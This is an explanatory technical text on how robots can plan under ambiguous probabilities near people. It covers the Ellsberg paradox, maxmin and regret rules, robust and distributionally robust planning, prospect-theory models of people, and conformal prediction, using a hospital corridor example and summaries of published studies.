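People very often prefer I to II, and IV to III. If they were maximising expected utility, the preference for I would mean that P(red) > P(black). The preference for IV would mean that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore that P(black) > P(red). No probabilities satisfy both conditions, however much the person values $100. The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires the ranking of two actions to ignore any event in which they pay the same. Yellow is such an event, because I and II pay the same on it, and so do III and IV.

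Bets I and IV have known probabilities of one third and two thirds, while the probabilities for II and III depend on the unknown mix. Ellsberg concluded that people consider both the likelihoods and the quality of their information about them, and he called this second factor ambiguity. His evidence came from putting the bets to colleagues and others under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions". But several people who knew the axioms well, including Savage, stood by their choices after thinking them over.

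### Acting on a range of probabilities

A Bayesian planner reduces the range to one number by putting a probability distribution, or prior, over the possible values and averaging them. If it treats every value from 0.02 to 0.10 as equally likely, the average is 0.06, passing has an expected cost of 7.88, and the robot passes. The expected cost rises in a straight line with the probability, so the choice in a single encounter depends on the prior's average and not its spread.

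Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, keep the whole set. They score each action by its lowest expected utility over a set of priors and choose the action with the highest score. In terms of cost, the robot minimises

max over P in 𝒫 of Σₒ P(o | a) × C(o)

where 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the set of probability distributions that the robot treats as possible. Passing scores 11.8 and waiting 10, so the robot waits. The rule also reproduces the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, where the lowest expected payoffs of the four bets are about $33, $0, $33 and $67.

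Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from axioms weaker than the standard ones. In the standard theory, mixing two actions with the same third action never changes which of the two is preferred. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has the same result in every state, because any other action might serve as a hedge. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that a person who is indifferent between two actions finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either. In the urn example, anyone who tosses a fair coin to choose between black and yellow wins with probability one third, whatever the urn's mix of those colors. Their theorem shows that anyone who satisfies the axioms follows the rule with some set of priors, but it does not determine which set a robot should have.

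A less pessimistic rule, which Ellsberg attributes to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Hurwicz's criterion originally used the payoffs themselves, but it works in the same way with expected costs:

H(a) = w × (highest expected cost) + (1 − w) × (lowest expected cost)

For passing, this is 3.96 + 7.84*w, so the robot waits only if w, the weight on the worst case, is more than about 0.77. Ellsberg's version replaces the best case with the best estimate and weights that estimate by the decision maker's confidence in it. If the estimate is 0.05, the robot waits when its confidence is below about 0.37.

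Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler credit to Savage, compares each action with the one that would have been best. If the true probability is 0.02, passing is best and waiting has a regret of 6.04. If it is 0.10, waiting is best and passing has a regret of 1.8. The robot chooses the action with the smaller maximum regret, so it passes. With two actions and losses like these, the rule gives the same choice as assuming the probability is the midpoint of the range, 0.06.

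| Rule | Passing | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prior, every value equally likely | 7.88 | 10 | Pass |
| Worst expected cost | 11.8 | 10 | Wait |
| Weighted, 0.5 on the worst case | 7.88 | 10 | Pass |
| Weighted, 0.8 on the worst case | 10.23 | 10 | Wait |
| Largest regret | 1.8 | 6.04 | Pass |

All these rules use the same range and costs, so recognising that the probability is ambiguous does not settle what the robot should do. Even a single rule can give different answers depending on how the designer applies it. Without any probabilities, the robot would have to work out regret for each outcome. Passing would have a regret of 90 if the patient stepped across, and waiting would have a regret of 8 if she did not, so minimax regret would make the robot wait.

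Minimax regret also does not give a stable ranking of actions, as Ellsberg mentions in a footnote. Suppose a side corridor opens, with an expected cost of 12 if the true probability of a collision is 0.02 and 4 if it is 0.10. The largest regrets are now 7.8 for passing, 6.04 for waiting and 8.04 for the side corridor. The robot therefore switches from passing to waiting when the side corridor opens, even though it does not take that route.

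### Aversion to risk as a set of distributions

Worst-case expectations are closely related to the risk measures for known probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem about coherent risk measures, which are those that satisfy the first four of the six axioms for deposits. Every such measure can be written as

ρ(Z) = max over p in 𝒫 of E_p[Z]

where 𝒫 is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Minimising a coherent risk measure is therefore the same as minimising the worst expected cost over some ambiguity set.

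For the CVaR of the worst fraction α of cases, the set contains every distribution that raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1/α. If the hospital knows that the probability of a collision is 0.05, the CVaR of the worst 10 per cent lets that probability rise to 0.5, which makes the expected cost of passing 51, the same as the average over the tail. For the worst 50 per cent, the probability can rise to 0.10 and the score is 11.8, exactly what the worst-case rule gives for the range from 0.02 to 0.10. Someone who sees the robot wait therefore cannot tell whether its designers wanted to avoid a risk they had measured or had no good measurement of it.

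Because of this equivalence, a designer can also easily apply the same caution twice. If the designer applies the worst-10-per-cent CVaR to the highest probability in the ambiguous range, the collision probability used in the calculation rises from 0.10 to 1. Passing then scores 100, as it does for a planner that considers only the worst outcome.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) applies the worst-case rule to a sequence of choices. An ordinary MDP has one distribution over next states for each state and action, while a robust MDP has a set of them. The designer can build each set by counting what followed that action in the log and putting a confidence interval around each frequency. For the two hospitals whose logs both gave an estimate of 0.05, the worst expected cost of passing is about 8.4 with a thousand encounters, so the robot passes, and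 about 26.5 with twenty, so it waits. The robot's choices differ only because fewer encounters give a wider interval and therefore a larger set. A higher confidence level would widen both intervals.

The planner then works out a value V(s) for each state, the lowest total cost that it can guarantee from there:

V(s) = min over a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of { C(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

Robust value iteration starts with a guess for every V(s), puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation to get new values, and repeats the calculation with those until they settle. At each state, the inner maximum gives the worst distribution for each action, and the outer minimum gives the best action given those distributions. Theorists often describe the inner step as a move by an imaginary opponent called "nature".

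This method works because the worst-case distribution can be found separately for each state and action. If one unknown distribution governed the whole trip, the worst case at one state would depend on what the robot did at all the others, and the planner could not solve the problem one state at a time. The nested risk measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend for sequences have the same structure. Each one-step measure is a maximum over a set of distributions, so nesting them takes a new worst case at every step.

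A planner that assumes the worst case separately for each decision can be too cautious. Suppose the robot must pass a patient twice, on her left going out and on her right coming back. Her walking frame pulls to one side, but nobody knows which. The probability that she drifts into the robot is 0.10 on that side and 0.02 on the other. Whichever side is worse, passing both times has an expected cost of 15.76, which is less than the 20 for waiting both times. But a planner that picks the worst case separately uses 0.10 for each pass, gets 23.6 and waits, even though the frame cannot pull to both sides. Chow and Pavone's up-and-down gamble looks worse when evaluated step by step for the same reason.

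Fixed sets of probabilities also prevent learning. If the probabilities can change to any others in the set at every encounter, the robot can't use a hundred safe passes to predict the next one. It becomes less cautious only if its software recalculates the sets as it records more encounters.

### Does ambiguity aversion make a robot irrational?

Bayesians object that the worst-case rule counts bad possibilities twice. Ellsberg described their complaint that a person's best estimate already includes everything she knows, so she should use it and stop worrying about how little she knows. His imagined opponent replies, "I'd back it if we were betting with pennies", but when the stakes are high, she wants to know how much she might reasonably expect to lose. This reply suits a robot near a frail patient better than one choosing a route through an empty store room.

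Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) raise a more technical objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting sunk costs affect a decision.

The corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose a long log establishes that 5 per cent of patients step across. Half of all patients wear blue wristbands and half wear green, but nobody knows whether colour is related to stepping across. Those who do might all wear blue, all wear green, or be split in any proportion. Before the robot sees a wristband, passing has an expected cost of 6.9 and waiting costs 10, so it plans to pass. Once it sees either colour, the probability that the patient steps across could be anything from 0 to 0.10. The worst expected cost of passing is then 11.8, so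 the robot waits. By its own scoring, it would do better not to see the wristband. A Bayesian planner that considers the two colours equally likely to be the risky one passes whichever it sees. Free information never raises a Bayesian planner's expected cost, because the planner can always ignore it.

Replying to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that these results, including the refusal of free information, come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the corridor, the robot must weigh what it might learn from the wristband against the value of keeping to its plan. A programmer can settle the trade-off by forbidding the robot to revise its plan, but the robot then loses the same flexibility as it would with a fixed CVaR plan.

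Another remedy is to use separate worst cases from the beginning, as a robust MDP does. The robot then assumes a probability of 0.10 for each colour, scores passing at 11.8 and always waits. This removes the reversal, but the robot plans as if 10 per cent of patients step across, although the logged rate is 5 per cent. The Bayesian objection is therefore most serious when a hospital knows the overall rate well but not how the risk differs between patients, which is probably common. It is less serious when the overall rate is a guess.

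### Distributionally robust planning

People do not move between a few discrete states, so many motion planners use sampled trajectories instead. Distributionally robust planning generally proceeds in four steps:

1. The robot collects past movements or generates forecasts of where people may go.
2. It gives each sample equal probability, which produces a nominal distribution.
3. It forms an ambiguity set of distributions that lie within a chosen distance, or radius, of the nominal one.
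4. It chooses the motion with the lowest worst-case expected cost over the set, or one that meets a safety limit under every distribution in it.

The distance determines which alternative distributions the robot considers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. A KL set around the samples can make a sampled trajectory more likely but cannot add a new one. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein set can include movements that no sample contained. Other planners consider every distribution with a given mean and covariance. *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) combines several such sets to represent an obstacle with more than one typical way of moving, and updates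 the sets as data arrive.

In the corridor, the radius has the same effect as the width of the range. If moving probability from "keeps her line" to "steps across" uses up radius equal to the amount moved, a nominal probability of 0.05 that she steps across can rise to 0.05 plus the radius. The robot passes if the radius is below about 0.032 and waits if it is larger.

In theory, a designer can choose a radius large enough that the set contains the true distribution with, say, 95 per cent confidence, and reduce it as data accumulate, but designers often choose it for other reasons. In *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control* (2025), a study of robot arms, the researchers chose the radius and the number of samples to keep the safety limit compatible with the motors' limits. A radius chosen this way keeps the arm moving but does not measure how much the designers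 know. *U-OBCA* (2026) reports a real-world trial, with the radius set to 0.001, in which the robot had to pass a parked scooter and a parked bicycle in a bicycle lane 2.5 metres wide. No people were involved. Every method tested succeeded in all ten of its runs, so the trial does not show whether robustness prevented any failures.

### A test among recorded pedestrians

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested several ambiguity sets on recordings of real pedestrians. They used SocialGAN, a neural network that takes eight frames of people walking as input and generates possible versions of the next twelve. The robot had to choose its velocities for all twelve steps in advance. They chose four start and goal positions in each of 50 recorded scenes, all with some forecast danger on the straight path.

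Their own planner limits the worst case to distributions that a trajectory generator could produce. It measures the distance between distributions by Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed variant of Wasserstein distance that a computer can estimate from samples alone. Coming within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian counted as a collision, and within 0.8 metres as a near miss.

| Planner | Collisions | Near misses | Reached goal |
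|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL set | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Generator-based set | 11 | 55 | 195 |
| Wasserstein set | 34 | 72 | 142 |

The Wasserstein planner kept the largest average minimum distance from pedestrians, 1.02 metres, but had the most collisions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to worst cases in which sampled pedestrians move in ways that real ones do not, so the robot takes distorted routes to avoid them. Planning for a larger set of possibilities can therefore make a robot more likely to hit real pedestrians.

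The test gives good evidence that the generator-based set improved on the plain forecast, with half the collisions and about half the near misses. The generator-based set's advantage over the KL set is less certain for collisions, because it rests on three cases in 200 tasks drawn from only 50 scenes. The recorded pedestrians also could not react to the robot, whereas on a real pavement some would have stepped aside and others might have stepped into its new path.

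Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the worst case can depart from the forecast:

|worst expected cost − forecast expected cost| ≤ L × √(r + ε log M)

Here *r* is the radius, M is the number of samples, ε is the amount of smoothing, and L is the fastest rate at which the cost can change with people's positions. The radius therefore limits how much extra caution is added. This limit is useful only if the cost changes gradually, because a cost that jumps on contact has no finite L.

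Other studies provide weaker support for using these planners near people. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026) applies an ambiguity set to the filter that estimates the robot's state. In a simulation with replayed pedestrians, the robot had a lower collision rate with this filter than with two others, but again the pedestrians could not respond to the robot. In *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments*, Long, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran a distributionally robust controller on physical wheeled robots among moving obstacles.

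### Outcomes nobody listed

An ambiguity set can be wide and still leave out the event that matters. If the robot in the corridor considers only whether the patient will keep walking straight or step across, no range of probabilities for those two outcomes covers a patient who faints or a child who runs out from behind her. A KL set can't include a movement that is missing from the samples. A Wasserstein set can include new positions for the people the robot is tracking, but not a person it has failed to detect. Zhang and colleagues' restriction to plausible trajectories has a similar limitation, since the worst case leaves out any fall that the generator cannot produce.

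Such omissions can be hard to notice when an action is familiar. Ellsberg warned that confidence in a routine may come from "ignoring some treacherous possibilities", and that his own rule favours the status quo because the risks of keeping it seem well known. In the corridor, a waiting robot can block an emergency trolley or trip a nurse who is walking backwards with a bed, but waiting looks safe because the designer gave it a fixed cost of 10.

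A designer could add a catch-all outcome called "something else", with a cost of 1,000 and a probability of up to 0.01. If only passing can lead to this outcome, the worst expected cost of passing rises from 6.9 to about 16.8 and the robot waits. If waiting can lead to it too, the worst expected cost of waiting rises to 19.9 and the robot passes again. The choice depends on which actions the designer thinks have unknown dangers, and neither the log nor the ambiguity set contains that information.

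## Predicting people, and asking when the prediction is too wide

The corridor robot's collision probability of 0.05 came from a log that did not distinguish between patients. A robot with cameras or a laser scanner can instead watch the patient in front of it and estimate what she is likely to do. To do this, it needs a model that connects what people want with how they move.

### People who usually choose well

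The simplest useful model assumes that people tend to choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes. Roboticists call such people noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. If R(a) is the expected reward of action *a* for the person, the probability that she takes it is

P(a) = exp(θ R(a)) / Σ exp(θ R(a′))

The sum covers all the actions available to her, and θ measures how reliably she chooses well. When θ is 0, every action is equally likely. As θ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

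This formula and Bayes' rule together turn observations into predictions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine patients in ten are walking to the day room at the end of the corridor and one in ten to a bathroom on the other side. Turning across the corridor has a reward 2 higher than going straight on for someone who wants the bathroom, and 2 lower for someone who wants the day room. With θ at 1, a patient who wants the bathroom turns with probability 0.88, and one who wants the day room turns with probability 0.12. If the robot sees the walking frame turn, the probability that the patient wants the bathroom rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The probability that her next move also takes her across the corridor is then 0.46, compared with 0.20 for her first move, before the robot had seen anything.

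The errors in this model are random, so it cannot represent somebody who makes the same mistake every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) gives the example of a person who picks a route each day. If the robot takes the person's rewards as known, the model predicts the better route on the fifth day with high confidence, whatever the person did on the first four. The paper's alternative puts probabilities on whole policies, so a few days of choices can reveal a habit.

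### People who misjudge risk

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, studied a systematic error of a different kind, the way people judge gambles. With two options, the noisily rational model can never give the worse one a probability above one half. Kwon and colleagues replaced expected reward in the exponential formula with a value from cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory transforms both rewards and probabilities:

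v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^β for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Values of α and β below 1 shrink the differences between large amounts. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains. A γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and δ replaces γ for losses. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Tversky and Kahneman's estimates as 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values, a 5 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of about 11 per cent. A driver who faces a 5 per cent chance of a $500 ticket would then rather pay a certain fine of up to about $41 than take the risk, although the ticket costs only $25 on average.

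Kwon and colleagues put a similar choice to 30 people in an online survey. Participants imagined returning a rental car and coming to a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a different fine. The chance of a red light was either 95 or 5 per cent. Some questions stated the chance, others described what had happened to earlier drivers (19 red lights for 380 cars), and others gave no figure. Participants answered one set of questions with an eight-second limit and another with no limit.

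Most participants stopped in every condition, even at 5 per cent, where accelerating had the higher expected reward. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because participants chose the better option in 93 per cent of trials when it was far better than the other. The two models matched the choices about equally well at 95 per cent, but only prospect theory matched them well at 5 per cent. If a driverless car waiting to turn left had relied on the noisily rational model, it would have held back for an oncoming driver who was about to stop. The opposite mistake, turning in front of a driver who speeds up when she should stop, is more dangerous, but Kwon and colleagues tested that case only with simulated drivers.

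In their second task, a robot arm helped a person stack five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so its expected score was 21. Most of the 50 people in an online study chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people each had ten practice trials and then built one tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisily rational robot predicted the unstable one and often reached for the cup that the person wanted. People finished sooner with the prospect-theory robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants preferred this robot only marginally.

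The lab study shows that predicting the right tower helps, but gives less support to prospect theory itself. For the online tower choices, Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the answers and then tested them on the same answers. Prospect theory was almost certain to fit better, because it has several more adjustable numbers and the noisily rational model could not predict more than an even split. Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates would have predicted the wrong tower. They give the unstable tower a value of about 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, because the formula that exaggerates a small chance of a ticket also exaggerates a 20 per cent chance of 105 points. The stable tower has the higher value only if α is below about 0.81. A robot that had merely counted which tower people usually built would have made the same prediction as the fitted prospect theory model.

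Later work suggests that the parameters differ considerably from person to person. In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten participants hold the handle of a robot and reach a target 25 centimetres away within half a second. A screen showed the probability, from 10 to 90 per cent, that the robot would push the handle sideways instead of helping. Participants could relax or make the effort to brace against the push. One group braced more often as the push became more likely, while the other braced regardless of the probability, so a single set of parameters would describe neither group well.

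Tung and colleagues studied robots that learn what people want from their choices between pairs of robot actions. Someone who rejects a quick route because of a small chance of a collision may care a great deal about collisions, or may exaggerate small chances. A learner that assumes people maximise expected utility cannot tell which. In simulated corridors and doorways, a learner based on prospect theory chose better actions than the standard learner when the simulated users followed prospect theory, but worse ones when they maximised expected utility. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method with human participants. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reviews other psychological theories used for traffic, including risk allostasis, in which drivers adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they feel within a preferred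 range, and drift-diffusion models, in which evidence builds up until the driver commits to a gap.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot inferred irrational people's preferences from their behaviour. The inferences were far worse when the robot treated everybody as noisily rational than when it knew the type of irrationality. For instance, if a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby, a robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that they do not want the larger one further off. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) partly defends the simple model by proving that noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of modelling error, while the assumption of perfect rationality tolerates none. Noisy rationality is therefore a reasonable default, but a robot that relies on it needs a separate check on how often its predictions fail.

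### Turning past errors into a prediction set

Conformal prediction provides such a check, and it works with any predictor, including the neural networks that forecast pedestrians' paths. It uses past prediction errors to build a set that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For a target miss rate *m*, the basic method has four steps:

1. Run the predictor on *n* past encounters that played no part in its training.
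2. Record each error, such as the distance between where the predictor placed the person one second ahead and where she actually was.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − m), rounded up.
4. Draw a circle with that radius around the next prediction.

Suppose a hospital has recorded 19 past prediction errors, in centimetres: 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 34, 38, 45 and 70. For a miss rate of 10 per cent, the radius is the 18th smallest error (20 × 0.9 = 18), which is 45 centimetres. A robot that stays out of a circle of that radius around the predicted position will, nine times in ten, avoid the place where the patient turns out to be.

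If nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. This holds for any error distribution and any predictor, though a poor predictor gives a larger circle.

The condition that nothing distinguishes the new encounter from the old ones is called exchangeability, and it means that every ordering of the old and new data is equally likely. It fails when the way people move changes. Suppose visiting hours begin, people walk faster, and every error doubles. The 45-centimetre circle now covers only errors that would previously have been below 22.5 centimetres, so it contains the person between 60 and 65 per cent of the time, although the software would still report 90 per cent.

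Even without such a change, the 90 per cent figure is an average over the sets of 19 errors that the hospital might have collected. About one such set in twelve gives a circle that holds fewer than 80 per cent of future patients, though more data makes this less likely. The 90 per cent figure also applies to only one person at one moment. If the robot draws a separate 90 per cent circle around each of twenty people and their errors are independent, all twenty stay inside their circles only about 12 per cent of the time.

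### Crowds that move in a new way

Adaptive conformal prediction corrects the radius as the robot goes along. After each prediction, the software applies

new radius = old radius + η × (miss − m)

where "miss" is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 if not, and η sets the speed of the correction. With *m* at 0.1 and η at 10 centimetres, every miss adds 9 centimetres and every success removes 1. The radius stops drifting only when misses make up a tenth of the predictions. But the correction follows the error, so when a crowd changes suddenly the robot gets some predictions wrong before the circle catches up.

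Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replace the circle with an ellipse. Forecasts often go wrong mainly in one direction, and a circle large enough for that direction blocks floor that the person is unlikely to enter. An ellipse that reaches 60 centimetres forward and 20 to the side has a third of the area of a circle with a 60-centimetre radius. For each pedestrian, the software stores the past errors *e*, each with a forward and a sideways part, and computes

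M = (I + Σ e eᵀ) / (1 + number of errors)

I is the identity matrix, so the ellipse starts as a circle. Repeated errors in one direction stretch M and the ellipse along that direction. The adaptive rule then sets its overall size.

Li and colleagues trained a robot by reinforcement learning to reach its goal while keeping clear of people and ellipses. They used CVaR to set the strength of the safety penalty, which could rise whenever the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of recent training episodes went above a limit.

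The tests put the robot among 20 simulated people in a space 12 metres square, with 1,250 episodes in each condition. In training, people walked at about 1 metre a second. In the "crossing" test, 11 or 12 of them cut across the robot's route at about 1.8 metres a second. In the "merging" test, 10 to 14 converged on a narrow area from both sides. In the third test, three quarters of the people sped up partway through, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their usual speed. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. CrowdNav++ is a learned planner that uses predicted paths, and GenSafeNav adds adaptive circles.

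| Crowd | CrowdNav++ | GenSafeNav | Ellipses with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 12.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Crossing | 39.4 | 26.8 | 21.4 |
| Merging | 35.1 | 19.9 | 13.3 |
| Speeding up | 45.8 | 30.1 | 24.3 |

The new method had fewer collisions than either learned competitor in every test, but its collision rate rose six- to elevenfold when the crowd changed. An older rule-based planner collided in only 16.8 per cent of the crossing episodes, mostly because it ran out of time in 81 per cent of them. In the familiar crowd, Li and colleagues' robot also spent more time close to people than GenSafeNav did.

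They repeated the three changed-crowd tests with the same CVaR training but with circles instead of ellipses. The collision rates were 25.5, 15.2 and 25.1 per cent. The ellipses therefore account for most of the gain over GenSafeNav in the crossing crowd, and the training accounts for most of the gain in the other two crowds. The ellipses helped least when people sped up, which affects their pace more than the direction of the flow.

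The prediction sets were meant to contain the pedestrian 90 per cent of the time, but in the crossing crowd they fell short. The ellipses contained the pedestrian 81 per cent of the time for predictions a quarter of a second ahead and 79 per cent for half a second. The circles reached only 77 and 73 per cent, with more than twice the area. The sets fell short partly because the software caps their size to leave the robot room to move, which cancels the coverage guarantee. Coverage also dipped below these averages at the worst time. Ten seconds into the crossing episodes, coverage a quarter of a second ahead had fallen to 74 per cent for the ellipses and 52 per cent for the circles. By twenty seconds it had recovered to about 90 per cent for both.

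Li and colleagues also ran the trained policy on a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner, without retraining it. They ran the software on a laptop with no graphics processor. They present the trial in a video, without collision rates or other measurements, so the trial shows that the software can control a physical robot but not how safely it does so.

### Calibrating the danger instead of the position

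A large error about someone who is walking away does no harm, while a small error about someone close by may matter a great deal. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, therefore calibrate errors in a safety score and not in people's positions. Their score starts from

h = d² − 1

where *d* is the distance to the person in metres, so *h* is negative whenever the robot is within a metre of her. A filter accepts a command only if *h* plus its rate of change is at least zero, with a small allowance for the time between commands. The robot may approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets near. The rate of change depends on what the person does next, which the robot has to predict, so the filter also demands a safety margin.

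Conformal risk control sets the margin to the smallest value that keeps the average excess across past errors below a limit. The excess is the amount by which an error in the score exceeds the margin, and errors within the margin count as zero. If nine of ten past errors were below 0.5 and the tenth was 0.6, a margin of 0.5 would leave an average excess of 0.01, ignoring a correction for sample size. Successive moments in an encounter are not exchangeable, so Gonzales and colleagues give later errors more weight and add a term for any remaining dependence.

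Markov's inequality turns a limit on the average excess into a limit on probability. If the average excess is 0.01, the chance that the excess is above 1 is at most 1 per cent. Guaranteeing 99 per cent safety under the theorem therefore requires adding another 1 to the margin, and more if the data are far from exchangeable. The result covers a single step of a tenth of a second. Multiplying 99 per cent over the 80 steps of an eight-second encounter gives about 45 per cent.

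In practice, a neural network estimates the margin from the current situation. Gonzales and colleagues compared this version with a fixed margin and with a filter that ignores uncertainty about people. They ran two tests, one with 100 head-on meetings with a single simulated person and one with 500 runs among pedestrians simulated by a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

| Filter | Collisions, one person | Reached goal, one person | Collisions, crowd | Reached goal, crowd |
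|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin for uncertainty | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adaptive margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin gives by far the best balance, but its rate of safety violations in the crowd was 53.2 per cent, compared with 49.0 per cent for the fixed margin. These violations include coming too close without touching. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot does not meet its 99 per cent target and attribute this to the network's errors. They also expect both versions to perform worse when people move differently from those in the calibration data. The recordings contain no robots, so the pedestrian model had no examples of how people react to one. Solving this problem requires a different kind of planning.

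### When the robot should ask

A wide prediction set matters only when it affects what the robot should do. If the patient may be going to the day room or to the lounge beside it, and both lie straight ahead, the robot should pass her in either case. If she may be going to the bathroom, it should wait. She could resolve this second uncertainty by telling the robot where she is going.

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a method called Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP). A predictor assigns a confidence score to each intention in a fixed list. The software discards intentions that score below a threshold, plans the best action for each of the rest, and merges intentions that lead to the same action. If one action remains, the robot takes it. If several remain, the robot asks the person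 what she wants and acts on the answer. If none remain, it stops and the task counts as a failure.

A low threshold keeps more intentions, so the robot asks more and errs less. To choose the threshold, Lidard and colleagues ran the system on 400 sample encounters with known intentions. They tried 2,000 thresholds and five settings of a parameter that controls how extreme the confidence scores are. They kept a combination only if the data rejected the hypothesis that its true error rate was above the permitted limit. With a limit of 15 per cent, a combination passes if it makes no more than about 40 errors in the 400 encounters, compared with the 60 that a true error rate of 15 per cent would produce on average.

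The guarantee is that, with 99 per cent confidence over the random draw of the calibration sample, the robot's set omits the correct action in at most 15 per cent of new encounters of the same kind. This limit can cover a whole sequence of decisions if the calibration uses the lowest confidence that the correct intention received at any step. The user can also cap how often the robot asks for help. A wrong action may lead to situations that the calibration never covered, so to keep requests below 30 per cent overall with an error limit of 15 per cent, the software has to calibrate the request rate to 15 per cent. If the two limits are too strict, no combination of settings meets both, and the user has to relax one.

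Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP on two simulated tasks, with an error limit of 15 per cent, and on two tasks with physical robot arms, with a limit of 25 per cent. They compared it with a robot that never asks and with KnowNo, an earlier method that uses ordinary conformal prediction.

| Task | Success, never asks | Success, RCIP | Asks, RCIP | Asks, KnowNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, five narrow hallways | 59% | 86% | 27% | 58% |
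| Moving around a person in a house | 61% | 86% | 0% | 58% |
| Sorting household objects | 58% | 76% | 87% | 98% |
| Sorting with two arms | 40% | 75% | 85% | 93% |

In the hallways, asking in about a quarter of tasks cut failures from 41 to 14 per cent. The house result is hard to explain, because a robot that never needs to ask should do about as well as one that is not allowed to. The savings on the physical arms were modest. The open-ended sorting task relied on GPT-4V, a vision-language model several generations old, so its request rate is weak evidence about current systems. A better predictor reduces the need to ask. With three successively better predictors in the hallways, the request rate fell from 27 to 4 to 0 per cent, while success stayed at 86 per cent or higher.

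### People who cannot answer

RCIP treats every answer as correct. In the corridor, suppose that a question costs *c* in delay and annoyance. If patients always answer truthfully and do what they have said, the robot passes those who will keep their line and waits for the others, with an expected cost of

c + 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = c + 2.4

This is lower than the 6.9 for passing without speaking, as long as *c* is below 4.5. The confused patients step across with probability 0.41. If half of those about to step across say they are not, asking and believing the answer has an expected cost of *c* + 23.7, compared with 10 for waiting, so a robot does better not to ask them. A small child, someone who speaks another language, or a patient too breathless to talk poses a similar problem. Lidard and colleagues say that their method needs a finite list of intentions and a person who can clarify hers.

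Even people who can answer may tire of it. Lidard and colleagues counted requests but did not report how people felt about them. A delivery robot that asked in 27 per cent of 200 daily encounters would ask patients and staff 54 questions a day. Some of them would probably start answering without paying attention, making their answers less reliable than the calibration assumes.

Time is a stricter limit on when a robot can ask. If a patient and a robot are two metres apart and each moves towards the other at one metre a second, they meet in one second. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in that time. When there is no time for an answer, the robot needs a default action, usually slowing down or stopping, which can itself cause harm.

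### What 90 per cent means for an unusual person

A coverage rate of 90 per cent is an average over everyone the robot meets. If wheelchair users make up 2 per cent of encounters, a predictor could miss every one of them and still reach 90 per cent overall by covering 91.8 per cent of everybody else. The same could happen to any group that makes up less than a tenth of encounters. RCIP's limit on errors has the same weakness, since the permitted 15 per cent could all fall on the same few people.

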